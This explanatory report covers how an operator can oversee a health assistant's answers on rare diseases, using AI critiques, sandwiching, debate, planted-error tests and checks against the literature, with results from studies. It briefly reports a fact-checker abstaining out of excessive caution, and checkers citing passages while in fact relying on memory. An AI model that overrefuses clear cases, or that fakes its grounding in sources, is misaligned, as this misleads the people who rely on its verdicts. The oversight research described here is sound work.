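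Suppose the critic identifies the real flaw in 60 per cent of the month's 560 bad answers, and the reviewers confirm 80 per cent of those flaws. The reviewers then catch 269 bad answers, or 48 per cent of the total. If the critic also raises a false objection to 30 per cent of the 19,440 good answers, and the reviewers wrongly accept a tenth of these objections, they reject 583 good answers, so only about a third of the answers they reject are bad. They also have to check nearly 6,200 critiques, which takes about 1,000 hours at ten minutes each. If the critic shares most of the assistant's blind spots and identifies only 20 per cent of the real flaws, the reviewers catch 90 bad answers for almost the same amount of work.

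### Sandwiching

Researchers test this kind of help with *sandwiching*, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts use the model to do the task, or try to make it do the task reliably, without help from experts or their writings. Experts then score the results. Cotra's example was people with no medical training trying to get sound medical advice from GPT-3, with clinicians checking the advice only at the end.

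The health assistant's operator could run a small test of this kind on diseases that its four specialists know. It could not run one on questions that no available person can answer, because nobody could tell whether reviewers with AI help were right more often, even if they agreed with each other more and felt more confident.

Researchers can sometimes reduce the experts' work by having them judge something simpler than the final product. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies sandwiching to people who describe the software they want in plain language. It evaluates the requirements the model writes instead of the finished program, because reviewing a large program takes a lot of expertise. The health assistant's operator could similarly ask a specialist to check only the dose in an answer, but would still need the specialist.

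### Early experiments with AI help

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version of sandwiching. Participants could chat freely with a model while they answered multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others concerned stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to read. The researchers used existing answer keys instead of experts.

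| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The people who used the model did better than either people or the model alone, but only four people's results counted for each task. The researchers excluded a fifth person from each task who did so well unaided that the model could add little expertise. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which would be impossible in real oversight. Even when the group's combined answer to an exam question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not good enough for high-stakes use.

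*Confirmation bias* later analysed their data and found that participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This suggests that the gain on exam questions may have come mainly from participants using their own answer when they knew it and the model's when they didn't. Someone who knows 43 of 100 answers and guesses the rest from four options will score about 57. The model's accuracy with a plain prompt was also 57 per cent. If it is that accurate on the questions the person doesn't know, accepting its answers to those raises the person's score to about 76. Participants scored almost exactly that, and the strategy requires no ability to detect the model's mistakes. It would do little for a pharmacist whose knowledge of a rare disease adds nothing to the model's.

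In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tested written critiques on a more realistic task. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used the ratings to train a critic, CriticGPT. It caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

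Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete critiques than reviewers working alone. They found no more problems than CriticGPT alone, but reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones, so an operator has to choose how many false objections its reviewers should sift through to catch one more mistake.

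CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly unrelated to code, that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". Second reviewers who saw a critique reporting a problem marked the answer down substantially in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for second reviewers without critiques. This comparison exaggerates how much the critiques helped, because the 24 per cent covers only answers that the critic had flagged, which were probably worse to begin with. Nobody established which answers were really flawed, so some reviewers may also have believed a false objection.

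### How many flaws critics find

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) assembled five datasets of long answers, some correct and some containing errors that experts had located or described. The fifth dataset covers three subjects and has a verdict on every sentence. The study asked models whether each answer was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it. The table shows how often the best model identified the error in a flawed answer.

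| Dataset | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Graduate-level science | 69% | Not tested |
| Mathematics | 87% | Not tested |
| Arguments about computer programs | 77% | 60% |
| Sentence by sentence: law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentence by sentence: surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentence by sentence: Lojban, an artificial language | 87% | 87% |

The 34 per cent for medical questions is a low baseline because it comes from one clinician, while the answer key draws on the views of several. Another model judged whether each description matched the experts', which adds some error. The models tested date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so current ones probably find more.

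Lojban is the closest of these subjects to a tail topic, because few people speak it and little text exists in it. OpenAI's o3 matched the human expert on Lojban, but every other model did significantly worse. The models differed less in surgery. As with AI judges, a good result on common illnesses may therefore not carry over to rare ones.

Critics are also much weaker when an answer reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason. In a set of such arguments about computer programs, the best model found the error only 40 per cent of the time, and human experts found it 26 per cent of the time. For example, a health assistant might use a faulty calculation that gives a safe dose for one infant but would give a dangerous dose for a heavier one. A critic that checks only whether the first infant's dose is plausible would miss the faulty calculation.

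Recchia and colleagues measured whether models could find flaws, but not whether a less qualified person could confirm them. Other experiments have tested how people respond to AI help that may be wrong.

### When reviewers know that the model is usually right

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The two studies in *Confirmation bias*, published in July 2025, put people in roughly the position of the operator's pharmacists. Participants knew little about the subjects and were told that the model was usually but not always right.

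In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. For each question, they gave an answer and how likely they thought it was to be right, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then gave a final answer. The model's answers, recorded beforehand, were right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the discussion. Separately, half learned that they could earn a £6 bonus if their way of questioning the model proved useful.

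Participants' accuracy rose from 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have reached 75 per cent by accepting the model's answer every time. They corrected 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, or 38 per cent, but their overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18 per cent of its right answers. Compared with always accepting the model's answer, they gained about nine right answers per 100 questions and lost about 13. In 20 of the 72 corrections, the model had simply supported the correct answer during the discussion. In 40, participants had drawn out contradictions, pieced together useful information, or both.

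On average, the discussion multiplied the odds that participants gave to the model's answer by about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. They could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but still moved towards the wrong ones. Reading arguments for both options made them move less. It improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The researchers had not planned the comparison for cases where the model was wrong, so it needs repeating. The bonus had no significant effect.

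The second study gave people more time and let them search the web. Each of 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they first gave their own probability for each option, then read a detailed answer by GPT-4, which was again right 75 per cent of the time. They spent about 20 minutes researching each question without using other AI systems. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer. This list resembles a critique, but it suggests where to look for flaws without claiming that there are any.

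| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4's answers alone | 75% |
| People who saw the answer | 74% |
| People who saw the answer and the suggested checks | 73% |
| Ten people who saw neither | 73% |

The suggested checks did not help. Among the first 67 participants, they made people significantly less accurate. This effect disappeared among the other 39, who had revised instructions and earned an extra 15 dollars for most correct answers. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the checks were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better checks might have helped.

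Research also made people, including those paid for accuracy, more confident in GPT-4's answer when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that participants took evidence for any part of the answer as support for its conclusion. In the health assistant's case, a reviewer might confirm the drug's name, the symptoms and the normal dose, then trust the repeat dose as well.

But the study does not show that seeing the answer caused the mistakes. The sources that people found may have been misleading, and the ten people who researched without any AI answer were no more accurate on average. Their results varied much more, though, and two of them, who got 90 and 88 per cent right, did better than all 106 people in the main study. The group is too small to show that independent research is better, but its results suggest that the choice of reviewer can matter more than the form of AI help.

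### Whether experts notice planted errors

In *planted-error tests*, researchers deliberately make some of the AI's output wrong and measure how often people notice. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) did this with an AI judge of teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and suitability for the intended student. They first rated every video without AI help, then saw the AI judge's scores and reasons, stated how far they agreed with each, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of the AI judge's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 26 valid planted errors.

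The raters disagreed with the AI judge's scores 44 per cent of the time when the scores contained a planted error and 10 per cent of the time when they were correct. They caught 55 per cent of four-point errors but only 29 per cent of two-point errors. Although they often spotted an error, they seldom changed their own ratings, revising 21 per cent where the AI judge's score contained a planted error and 17 per cent where it was correct.

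A low revision rate can be good or bad, because raters who keep their original rating resist wrong AI scores but also ignore right ones. Where the researchers had not altered the AI judge's scores, the raters' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw its output. Some of that drop may have come from rating the same video twice, because no group repeated the ratings without AI help.

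One video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they didn't know enough to judge it. The AI judge flagged the mistake, which anyone could confirm in a biology textbook. Critiques are most useful for errors like this, which reviewers miss but can check once they are pointed out.

The raters would probably have caught fewer errors on a harder subject. Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that people could not verify from the video, and many errors about rare diseases take outside knowledge to recognise. If the health assistant's reviewers caught 44 per cent of bad answers and rejected 10 per cent of good ones, they would reject 246 bad answers and 1,944 good ones each month, so only one in nine rejected answers would be bad.

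### Showing evidence instead of conclusions

Google DeepMind has combined two ways of using AI with human raters. In *hybridisation*, the AI grades the cases on which it is confident and people grade the rest. In *rater assistance*, the AI helps people with the cases they receive. Bridgers (2024) described the plan in *Scalable Oversight* as a kind of sandwich, in which the AI is a better fact-checker than the human raters but a worse one than experts.

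Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the approach on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. High-quality human raters had already established which sentences were accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its verdict was its most common judgement, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed with that verdict. It was right 87.7 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for the majority vote of people recruited online.

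The AI's confidence was 62 per cent or less on 280 sentences. On these, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for people. On the other 1,638 sentences, it was right about 92.4 per cent of the time. Sending the 280 uncertain sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy to:

(1,638 × 92.4% + 280 × 71.3%)/1,918 = 89.3%

The researchers then gave people different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. Only showing them the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved average accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this help raised accuracy from 71 to 79 per cent. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64 per cent, about the same as the 62 per cent without help.

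Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well raised accuracy to 86 per cent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation may simply defer to the AI. A critique that asserts a flaw is closer to the AI's reasoning and verdict than to a list of quotations.

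Overall accuracy reached 91.3 per cent with majority votes from people who had seen the evidence, but many of them may have practised in earlier rounds. In a later round, the evidence no longer gave experienced raters a significant advantage, and the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence together made them less accurate. Practice alone had raised unaided individuals' accuracy on the full set from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. An operator should therefore repeat its tests as reviewers gain experience, because help that works at first may later reduce their accuracy.

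Hybridisation also depends on the AI being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong. Jain and colleagues chose the 62 per cent threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so it may work less well on new ones. Reviewers would never see the AI's confident mistakes, so specialists still need to judge a random sample of the confident cases.

### Debate between two models

In *debate*, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge. Its supporters hope that a false claim will be harder to defend than to expose. Unlike with an ordinary critique, the judge also hears a defence of the answer, which may help the judge notice when a critic has invented a flaw.

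Some early experiments found that debate helped judges who lacked information that the debaters had. But as *Confirmation bias* points out, these experiments compared debate with a single adviser who argued for the correct answer only half the time. Most assistants are right much more often than that, so debate has to improve on trusting them. When Kenton and colleagues (2024) let the adviser choose which answer to defend, debate gave weak AI judges no consistent overall advantage, although it did help them when the adviser was wrong.

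Recent results with human judges are mixed. The participants in the 2025 study who read arguments for both options before talking to GPT-3.5 saw something close to a one-round debate, and they too did better when the model was wrong. Jain and colleagues also tried a one-round debate, showing raters one case for calling a sentence accurate and another for calling it inaccurate. These raters did no better than raters without help and significantly worse than those who saw only the evidence. The debate neither misled them when the AI was wrong nor helped them when it was right. They may have ignored it because it had twice as much text as any other kind of help. The researchers had not trained the model to argue for both sides.

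Debate may still be worth testing for the health assistant, because the rare wrong answers matter most. If the models disagree about valproate and one cites the warning, the pharmacist can look it up and settle the dispute. But if neither model knows how much of a vomited dose the infant absorbed, the pharmacist can only choose between two guesses.

### A protocol for reviewers with AI help

Reviewers should read each answer and record their verdict and how confident they are in it before they see the critique. This lets the operator measure how often critiques change verdicts for better or worse. It doesn't prevent reviewers from deferring to the AI, which participants in both 2025 studies did even after recording their own view. For high-stakes answers, reviewers should also look up the critical fact, such as the maximum dose, before they read the assistant's recommendation.

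The critique should quote the suspect sentence and give a source that the reviewer can open, without an overall verdict or confidence score. The reviewer marks each suspected flaw as confirmed, refuted or impossible to settle. The operator can send the unsettled ones to a specialist if the possible harm is serious. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (Wang, Spinde and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related safeguard for scientific publishing, that whoever writes a critique may not decide the outcome alone.

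To find out how well the reviewers do, the operator needs answers of known quality. It can start with ones that specialists have approved. At the failure and error rates used earlier, fewer than one in 200 of these would actually be bad. The operator then copies some of them and changes a dose, removes a warning or adds a dangerous drug. These altered copies must never reach users. Three kinds of test case are useful:

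- altered answers with the critic's real output, to test the critic and the reviewer together
- altered answers with a critique that reports no flaws, to test whether false reassurance misleads the reviewer
- unaltered answers with a plausible but false objection, to test whether the reviewer can reject it

Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones. McAleese and colleagues found that people had more trouble catching inserted bugs than natural ChatGPT bugs that reviewers had already noticed. The operator should therefore add real mistakes that specialists have found, although there will be only a few each month.

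The operator has to measure the false-alarm rate as carefully as the catch rate. Suppose reviewers catch 22 of 50 planted errors and reject ten of 100 good answers. The true catch rate is probably between 30 and 58 per cent, and the true false-alarm rate between 4 and 16 per cent. With 19,440 good answers a month, reviewers would then raise between about 800 and 3,100 false alarms. A useful test therefore needs several hundred good answers, which the specialists' log can supply over a few months.

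### Testing on the nearest topic that has experts

If a disease has no available experts, the operator can run a sandwiching test on the most similar disease that does. OTC deficiency, for example, is the most common urea cycle disorder, so a metabolic physician is more likely to be able to judge answers about it than about the rarer ones. The operator should use the specialist's verdicts to score reviewers working alone, reviewers with critiques, and the critic alone. If reviewers with critiques do no better than the critic alone, as in both 2025 studies, they add cost without improving accuracy. Judging 100 answers would take the specialists 25 hours, more than half the time the four of them have each month.

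A good result on OTC deficiency may not carry over to a disorder with only a dozen known patients. More has been published about OTC deficiency, so the critic is likely to know more and the reviewer can look more up. These effects multiply because a flaw is caught only if the critic finds it and the reviewer confirms it. If the critic finds 60 per cent of the flaws in answers about OTC deficiency and reviewers confirm 80 per cent of those, 48 per cent are caught. If the figures fall to 20 and 40 per cent for the rarer disorder, only 8 per cent are caught, and the operator can't detect the drop because it has no verdicts on answers about that disorder.

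The operator can look for a trend by repeating the test on several diseases with progressively less literature. If the catch rate falls from 50 to 35 to 20 per cent, assuming 50 per cent for the rarest disease would be reckless. A steady rate would be encouraging, but the test would still cover only diseases that somebody can judge. The operator can also plant errors that contradict the official prescribing information for a drug used in the rarest disease. This tests whether reviewers catch mistakes about documented facts, but not whether they catch mistakes on questions the documents leave open.

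Until such tests succeed, the operator should log these reviewers' verdicts separately and leave them out of judged coverage. A pharmacist with a critique may be qualified to judge whether a child with a urea cycle disorder can take valproate, but not how much medicine to repeat after the child vomits.

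## Checking answers against published literature

In *literature-grounded checking*, a program splits an answer into factual claims and tests each one against retrieved publications. This takes no specialist time per answer, and a pharmacist or librarian can confirm that a quoted passage supports a claim. The check can show that an answer is faithful to its sources, but not that the advice suits the patient. It is also of limited use for the many rare diseases on which little has been published.

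### From an answer to a set of verdicts

Suppose a boy has OTC deficiency and takes sodium phenylbutyrate to keep his ammonia down. His parent asks the health assistant how the condition is inherited, what the drug does, what to do if he vomits a dose, and whether valproate would help his seizures. The assistant replies: "The gene is on the X chromosome, so only boys become ill. The drug gives his body another way to get rid of nitrogen. If he vomits within 15 minutes, give half the dose again. Valproate controls many kinds of seizure in children."

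The checker first splits the answer into single claims. The opening sentence contains two, one true and one false, and a paper that places the gene on the X chromosome could seem to support both. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (Vinod, 2026) tested a system with and without splitting, using 300 biomedical claims. The full system had an F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and mistaken verdicts, of 66.7, compared with 60.3 without splitting.

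The checker then rewrites each claim so that it stands alone. Searching for "Give half the dose again" is useless without the drug, the disease and the time since the dose. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested rewriting on statements that cite papers in information science. Its program keeps only the part of a statement that the citation should support, makes the cited study the subject, and puts the remaining points into one clear sentence. A language model found 64 per cent of the relevant sentences in the cited papers when it searched with the rewritten statements, and 50 per cent with the original wording.

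Rewriting also improved the verdicts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.12 for nine small trained classifiers and by 0.10 for nine large language models, mostly because the evidence was better. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because they compare the best of seven set-ups with rewriting to the best of three without, on only 144 test citations.

Next, the checker searches a collection such as PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and selects the most relevant passages. To limit searching, Vinod's system first compares each claim with a single document and searches trusted websites only if the result is uncertain. These searches raised F1 from 62.0 to 66.7, although only a minority of claims triggered one. But the system never looks for contrary evidence when the first document seems conclusive.

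Finally, the checker decides whether the passages support the claim, contradict it or do neither. For the invented answer, the results might look like this:

| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The gene for OTC deficiency is on the X chromosome | Many papers | Supported |
| Only boys become ill with OTC deficiency | Reports of girls and women with high ammonia | Contradicted |
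| Sodium phenylbutyrate gives the body another way to remove nitrogen | Reviews and prescribing information | Supported |
| A child with OTC deficiency who vomits a dose of sodium phenylbutyrate within 15 minutes should receive half of it again | Nothing about repeat doses | No evidence found |
| Valproate controls many kinds of seizure in children | Many trials | Supported |

The operator still has to combine these results into a verdict on the answer. One rule is to reject an answer if the literature contradicts any important claim, and to call it unresolved if a high-stakes claim has no evidence. This is better than an average, here three out of five, which gives the claim about the chromosome as much weight as the one about the repeat dose. Counting claims also did badly in Vinod's tests, where F1 fell to 52.1 when a majority vote over the claims replaced a language model's overall judgement.

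False alarms add up in long answers. If the checker wrongly reports a contradiction for 5 per cent of true claims, and its errors are independent, it will reject about 40 per cent of answers that contain ten true claims.

The check is cheap enough to run on every answer. He and colleagues found that checking one citation costs about 1.2 US cents. At that price, checking five claims in each of the 20,000 rare-disease answers would cost about 1,200 dollars a month. The real cost would be higher, because their program didn't have to find the paper first.

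### When every claim is true and the answer is dangerous

The most dangerous sentence in the invented answer is the one about valproate, which passed the check. The sentence is true, but the answer leaves out the warning about ammonia, and a checker that tests only the claims in an answer can't detect what is missing.

The rewriting step could reveal the danger. The parent asked about a particular boy, so the sentence implies that valproate is suitable for a child with OTC deficiency. If the checker tests that claim instead, the prescribing information contradicts it. In contrast, He and colleagues instruct their program to remove implications that the citation isn't meant to support. That is right for judging whether an author has cited a paper fairly, but here it would hide the problem. However, if the rewriting step adds implications, the checker may reject an answer for something the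 answer never implied.

A second safeguard starts from the patient instead of the answer. For each drug the answer mentions, the program searches for warnings about giving that drug to people with the patient's disease, then checks whether the answer includes them. This catches only published warnings that apply to facts the parent mentioned. If the parent never said that the boy has OTC deficiency, the program won't search for warnings about it.

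Even a well-supported claim may not fit the case. A published dose may apply only above a certain weight, or to patients whose liver works normally. A literature search also cannot establish whether the assistant should have sent the family to hospital before discussing inheritance. A qualified person still needs to judge these questions.

### Failing to find the evidence and failing to use it

A checker can reach a wrong verdict by failing to find the evidence or by misreading it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by using one small open model to check the same 293 claims against two kinds of collection. The claims came from three public datasets: FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which contain statements to check against Wikipedia, and AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims to check against the web.

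The first collections were tiny and held only evidence that human annotators had selected, so almost any search would find it. The second collections were all of Wikipedia and, for each AVeriTeC claim, a large archive of web pages. The table shows the checker's errors on the 228 claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence.

| Where the error arose | Small collections | Full collections |
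|---|---|---|
| Evidence missing from the collection | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the collection but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence retrieved but dropped before the verdict | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong verdict with the full evidence in hand | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

With the small collections, 56 of the 62 errors occurred even though the model had all the reference evidence. With the full collections, 65 of the 90 errors involved evidence that was missing or that the search didn't find. These figures don't prove what caused each error, since another page could have settled a claim whose reference page was missing. For AVeriTeC, "full evidence" also had a weaker meaning in the larger collections: the checker had reached every cited page, but not necessarily the right passage.

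Many of the errors the system made with evidence in hand came from excessive caution. In 33 cases the evidence pointed to a clear verdict, but the system reported that it had too little information. The model held back in 15 of these. In the other 18, software rules meant to block poorly supported verdicts overrode the model's definite verdict. Sometimes the model missed a simple step, such as dividing two numbers to check a percentage. A medical checker with the same weakness might find a published dose per kilogram and not multiply it by a child's weight.

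The opposite mistake, giving a verdict without enough evidence, matters more for rare diseases. The annotators had marked 65 of the Wikipedia claims as having too little evidence for a verdict. When the checker searched the small collections, which often held nothing on the subject, it agreed on 49 of them. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it agreed on only 14 and almost always called the others supported or refuted. Pavlíček and colleagues did not examine whether these verdicts were justified, and some may have been. But a checker that searches for a very rare urea cycle disorder will usually find papers about a more common one, and it may treat them as evidence about the rare one.

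Letting the system choose its own searches did not clearly improve accuracy, though it took between eight and eleven model calls per claim in the full collections, compared with about one for a single search. The model was small and the researchers had used the same claims while developing the system, so the error rates don't carry over to current commercial checkers, but the method does. An operator that saves the retrieved passages with each verdict can use them to find out whether to spend money on a larger collection or a better model.

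Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, concluded from four datasets that retrieving evidence is the main bottleneck. Replacing the retrieved evidence with passages annotators chose raised the accuracy of two Llama models by 14 to 22 percentage points. Poor evidence could also be worse than none, as the larger model's accuracy in judging social-media posts about the climate fell from 54 to 35 per cent when it received retrieved scientific abstracts. The posts shared few words with the abstracts, and parents' questions are also unlikely to use the vocabulary of a metabolic journal.

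The same study suggests that some apparent errors are mistakes in the test itself. In a sample of 40 errors, two annotators agreed that 38 per cent were labelling mistakes or open to debate, but both annotators were Claude models, and they gave the same classification in only 72 per cent of cases. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 24 to 53 per cent. The figure can't be used to correct the accuracy scores, because nobody checked for wrong labels among the verdicts counted as right. An operator should have a person read a sample of the checker's apparent errors before trying to fix them.

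In scientific papers, the relevant sentence may also be buried in a long text. *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that checks whether the papers cited in a manuscript support its statements. The three passages it selected included the right one for 98 per cent of claims when it searched abstracts, but for only 68 per cent when it searched whole papers. On 145 pairs of statements and references from eight manuscripts, its verdict matched the annotator's 71 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were mild, with the tool choosing "partially supported" where the annotator chose "supported". The annotators did not see the tool's verdicts, but they started from passages it had proposed, so the 71 per cent figure may be somewhat too high.

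### Verdicts that come from memory

A checker may also base its verdict on what the model learned in training and then cite a passage that seems to fit. It can then share the assistant's mistakes, as an AI judge can.

In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this by deleting the sentences a model had cited and asking it again. A verdict that depended only on those sentences should change to "not enough information". On claims about biomedical research, four general-purpose models kept between 24 and 52 per cent of their original accuracy after the first deletion. Some of this retained accuracy was legitimate, because other sentences sometimes supported the same verdict. After four deletions, the models kept no more than 7 per cent of their original accuracy on these claims, but one model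 still kept 32 per cent on general-knowledge claims.

Training can largely fix the problem. The researchers trained a small Llama model on pairs of examples, one with the evidence and one without, where the right response was to abstain if the evidence was missing. After the first deletion, this model kept only 8 per cent of its accuracy on the biomedical claims. Ordinary training on claims with their evidence had the opposite effect, and the resulting model kept 90 per cent of its accuracy.

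All these models are small or old, but an operator can run the same test on any checker by taking claims it called supported, removing every passage that supports them, and running the check again. The operator can also change a dose in a retrieved passage and see whether the verdict changes too. If the verdict stays the same, the checker is working as an ordinary AI judge, even if it cites sources.

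### What "no evidence found" means

Topics with the fewest experts also have the least published literature. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (Deng, Wang and Stevenson, 2025) illustrates this with SciFact-Open, a test that uses a collection of 500,000 abstracts. The collection has 24 papers with evidence on the claim that genes partly determine obesity, but none on the claim that the protein LRBA controls levels of CTLA-4, another immune protein. PubMed lists about 499,000 papers on obesity and 270 on LRBA. Yet the LRBA claim is also true. Lacking LRBA causes a rare immune disorder, and people with this disorder have low levels of CTLA-4.

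Some checkers have no way to report that they found no evidence about a claim. The instructions in *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) allow up to five searches of PubMed and then only two verdicts, supported or refuted. Vinod's system marks a claim as refuted when the first document scores low for supporting it, but a document that doesn't mention the claim may score low too. The instructions in *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026) are safer because they include a third verdict, "unaddressed", and an explicit notice to the model when the search has returned nothing.

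Suppose 90 per cent of the health assistant's claims are true, for both common and rare diseases. For common diseases, the search finds support for 98 per cent of the true claims and evidence against 60 per cent of the false ones. For rare diseases, those figures fall to 60 and 30 per cent. The table shows what happens to 1,000 claims about each type of disease if the checker makes no other errors.

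| | Common illnesses | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 882 | 540 |
| Contradicted | 60 | 30 |
| No evidence found, claim true | 18 | 360 |
| No evidence found, claim false | 40 | 70 |
| Share of "no evidence" claims that are false | 69% | 16% |

If a search finds no published evidence for a claim about a common illness, that is a strong sign the claim is false, because the literature would almost certainly contain some evidence for a true one. But when a search finds no evidence for claims about rare diseases, five out of six of those claims are true.

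The operator therefore gets a misleading accuracy figure however it scores the claims that received no verdict. The rare-disease claims appear 97 per cent accurate if it counts these as right and 54 per cent accurate if it counts them as wrong. Leaving them out gives 95 per cent, which is still too high because false claims are less likely than true ones to receive a verdict. An accurate report would state that 57 per cent of the claims received a verdict and that overall accuracy lies between 54 and 97 per cent.

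The scoring rule matters even more if the operator uses it to train the assistant. Counting claims as right when there is no published evidence on them would reward invented details, since nobody has published anything about them. But if such claims counted as wrong, the assistant would learn to avoid true but little-known facts, including some that a parent needs.

### Why one paper is weak support

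Suppose a wider search finds a case report of an infant who vomited a dose, received half of it again and recovered. The checker can now call the claim supported, but the parent has hardly any more reason to trust it. The calculation behind the rule of three shows that if one patient came to no harm, the operator can be 95 per cent confident only that the risk of harm is below 95 per cent. Even if all twelve known patients with a disease came to no harm, the risk could still be as high as 22 per cent.

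Several papers may provide less evidence than their number suggests. The two or three physicians who treat a very rare disease often write most of the papers about it, and they may describe the same patient more than once. Later papers then cite theirs. Mocan and colleagues cite Greenberg's finding that an unsupported claim about muscle damage in inclusion body myositis, a rare disease, had spread through a network of 242 papers. A checker that counted papers would have rated that claim as very well supported.

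A checker should therefore trace a statement back to the paper that first reported the observation. This takes care, because references often don't support the statements they are cited for. Deng, Wang and Stevenson cite a study in which this was true of 11 to 41 per cent of references, depending on the field.

Old papers are another problem. The same authors describe a system for answering health questions whose F1 rose from 50.0 when it used papers published since 1980 to 58.7 when it used papers published since 2020. However, its precision fell from 64.2 to 59.7 per cent. For a rare disease, a date limit could remove the only paper there is. The checker should keep old papers, show their age, and look for newer guidance that replaces them. It should exclude retracted papers, and check the database's retraction notices to find them, because a saved copy of an abstract may not carry one.

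The log should then record something like "one case report, one patient, 2009, abstract only" instead of just "supported". The four specialists can decide in advance how strong the evidence must be for each kind of claim. A single report may be enough to show that a symptom can occur, but not that a repeat dose is safe.

### Measurements on rare diseases

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) checked the references in 36 answers from a system built for rare-disease questions. Every cited paper existed. GPT-4.1 then compared 200 claims with the abstracts of the papers cited for them. It classified 53 per cent of the abstracts as stating or implying the claim, 1 per cent as contradicting it, and 46 per cent as being on the right topic but not making the claim. A reviewer who checked only that each paper was real and relevant would have missed almost all of these mismatches.

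Some of the 46 per cent may have had support in the full papers, which GPT-4.1 did not read. Two of the 36 answers contributed no claims to the check because they reported a lack of evidence and cited nothing. Any check of citations will leave out such answers, where the literature is thinnest.

*Large Language Model Agents for Evidence Based Genetic Disease Severity Classification* (2026) reports more favourable results. The literature supported between 83 and 92 per cent of the agents' claims about genetic diseases, directly or by valid inference, depending on the severity tier. Between 6 and 14 per cent had no support. These figures are not comparable with the 53 per cent, because the two studies defined and measured support differently. The literature is also more likely to cover whether a disease causes hearing loss or intellectual disability than what to do about a vomited dose.

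Searching the literature helps models answer questions about unusual cases. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, built 639 questions from published case reports that few other papers had cited. Each question describes a patient whose situation standard guidelines no longer cover and asks what to do next. Eight physicians rated the questions, and the researchers kept only those that the physicians judged to be realistic and to have correct answers. GPT-5.2 got 56 per cent right from memory and up to 82 per cent when it could use passages from a collection of 53,617 case reports. Models still made many errors even when given the report on which the question was based.

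But the collection included the reports the researchers had used to write the questions, so the right precedent was always there to find, whereas a real parent's question may have none. An answer also counted as right if it recommended the treatment described in the report, but one patient's case doesn't show that the treatment was the best choice. GPT-5.2 helped write the questions and graded the answers, though physicians agreed with 93 per cent of a sample of its grades. The 82 per cent is best read as a measure of how well the model finds and follows a precedent.

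### Reporting how much could be checked

The *checkable share* is the proportion of claims that the checker finds enough evidence to support or contradict. It depends on what research exists and how much of it the operator can read. Mocan and colleagues found free full text for 58 per cent of 992 references overall, with 86 per cent in computer science and 35 per cent in biomedicine. More than half of the papers they could not obtain had no free copy anywhere. *DeepSciVerify* (2026) reports full text for 81 per cent of a different set of 412 cited papers, and at least an abstract for nearly 99 per cent. Abstracts often omit dosing details, so journal subscriptions may raise the checkable share more than a better model would.

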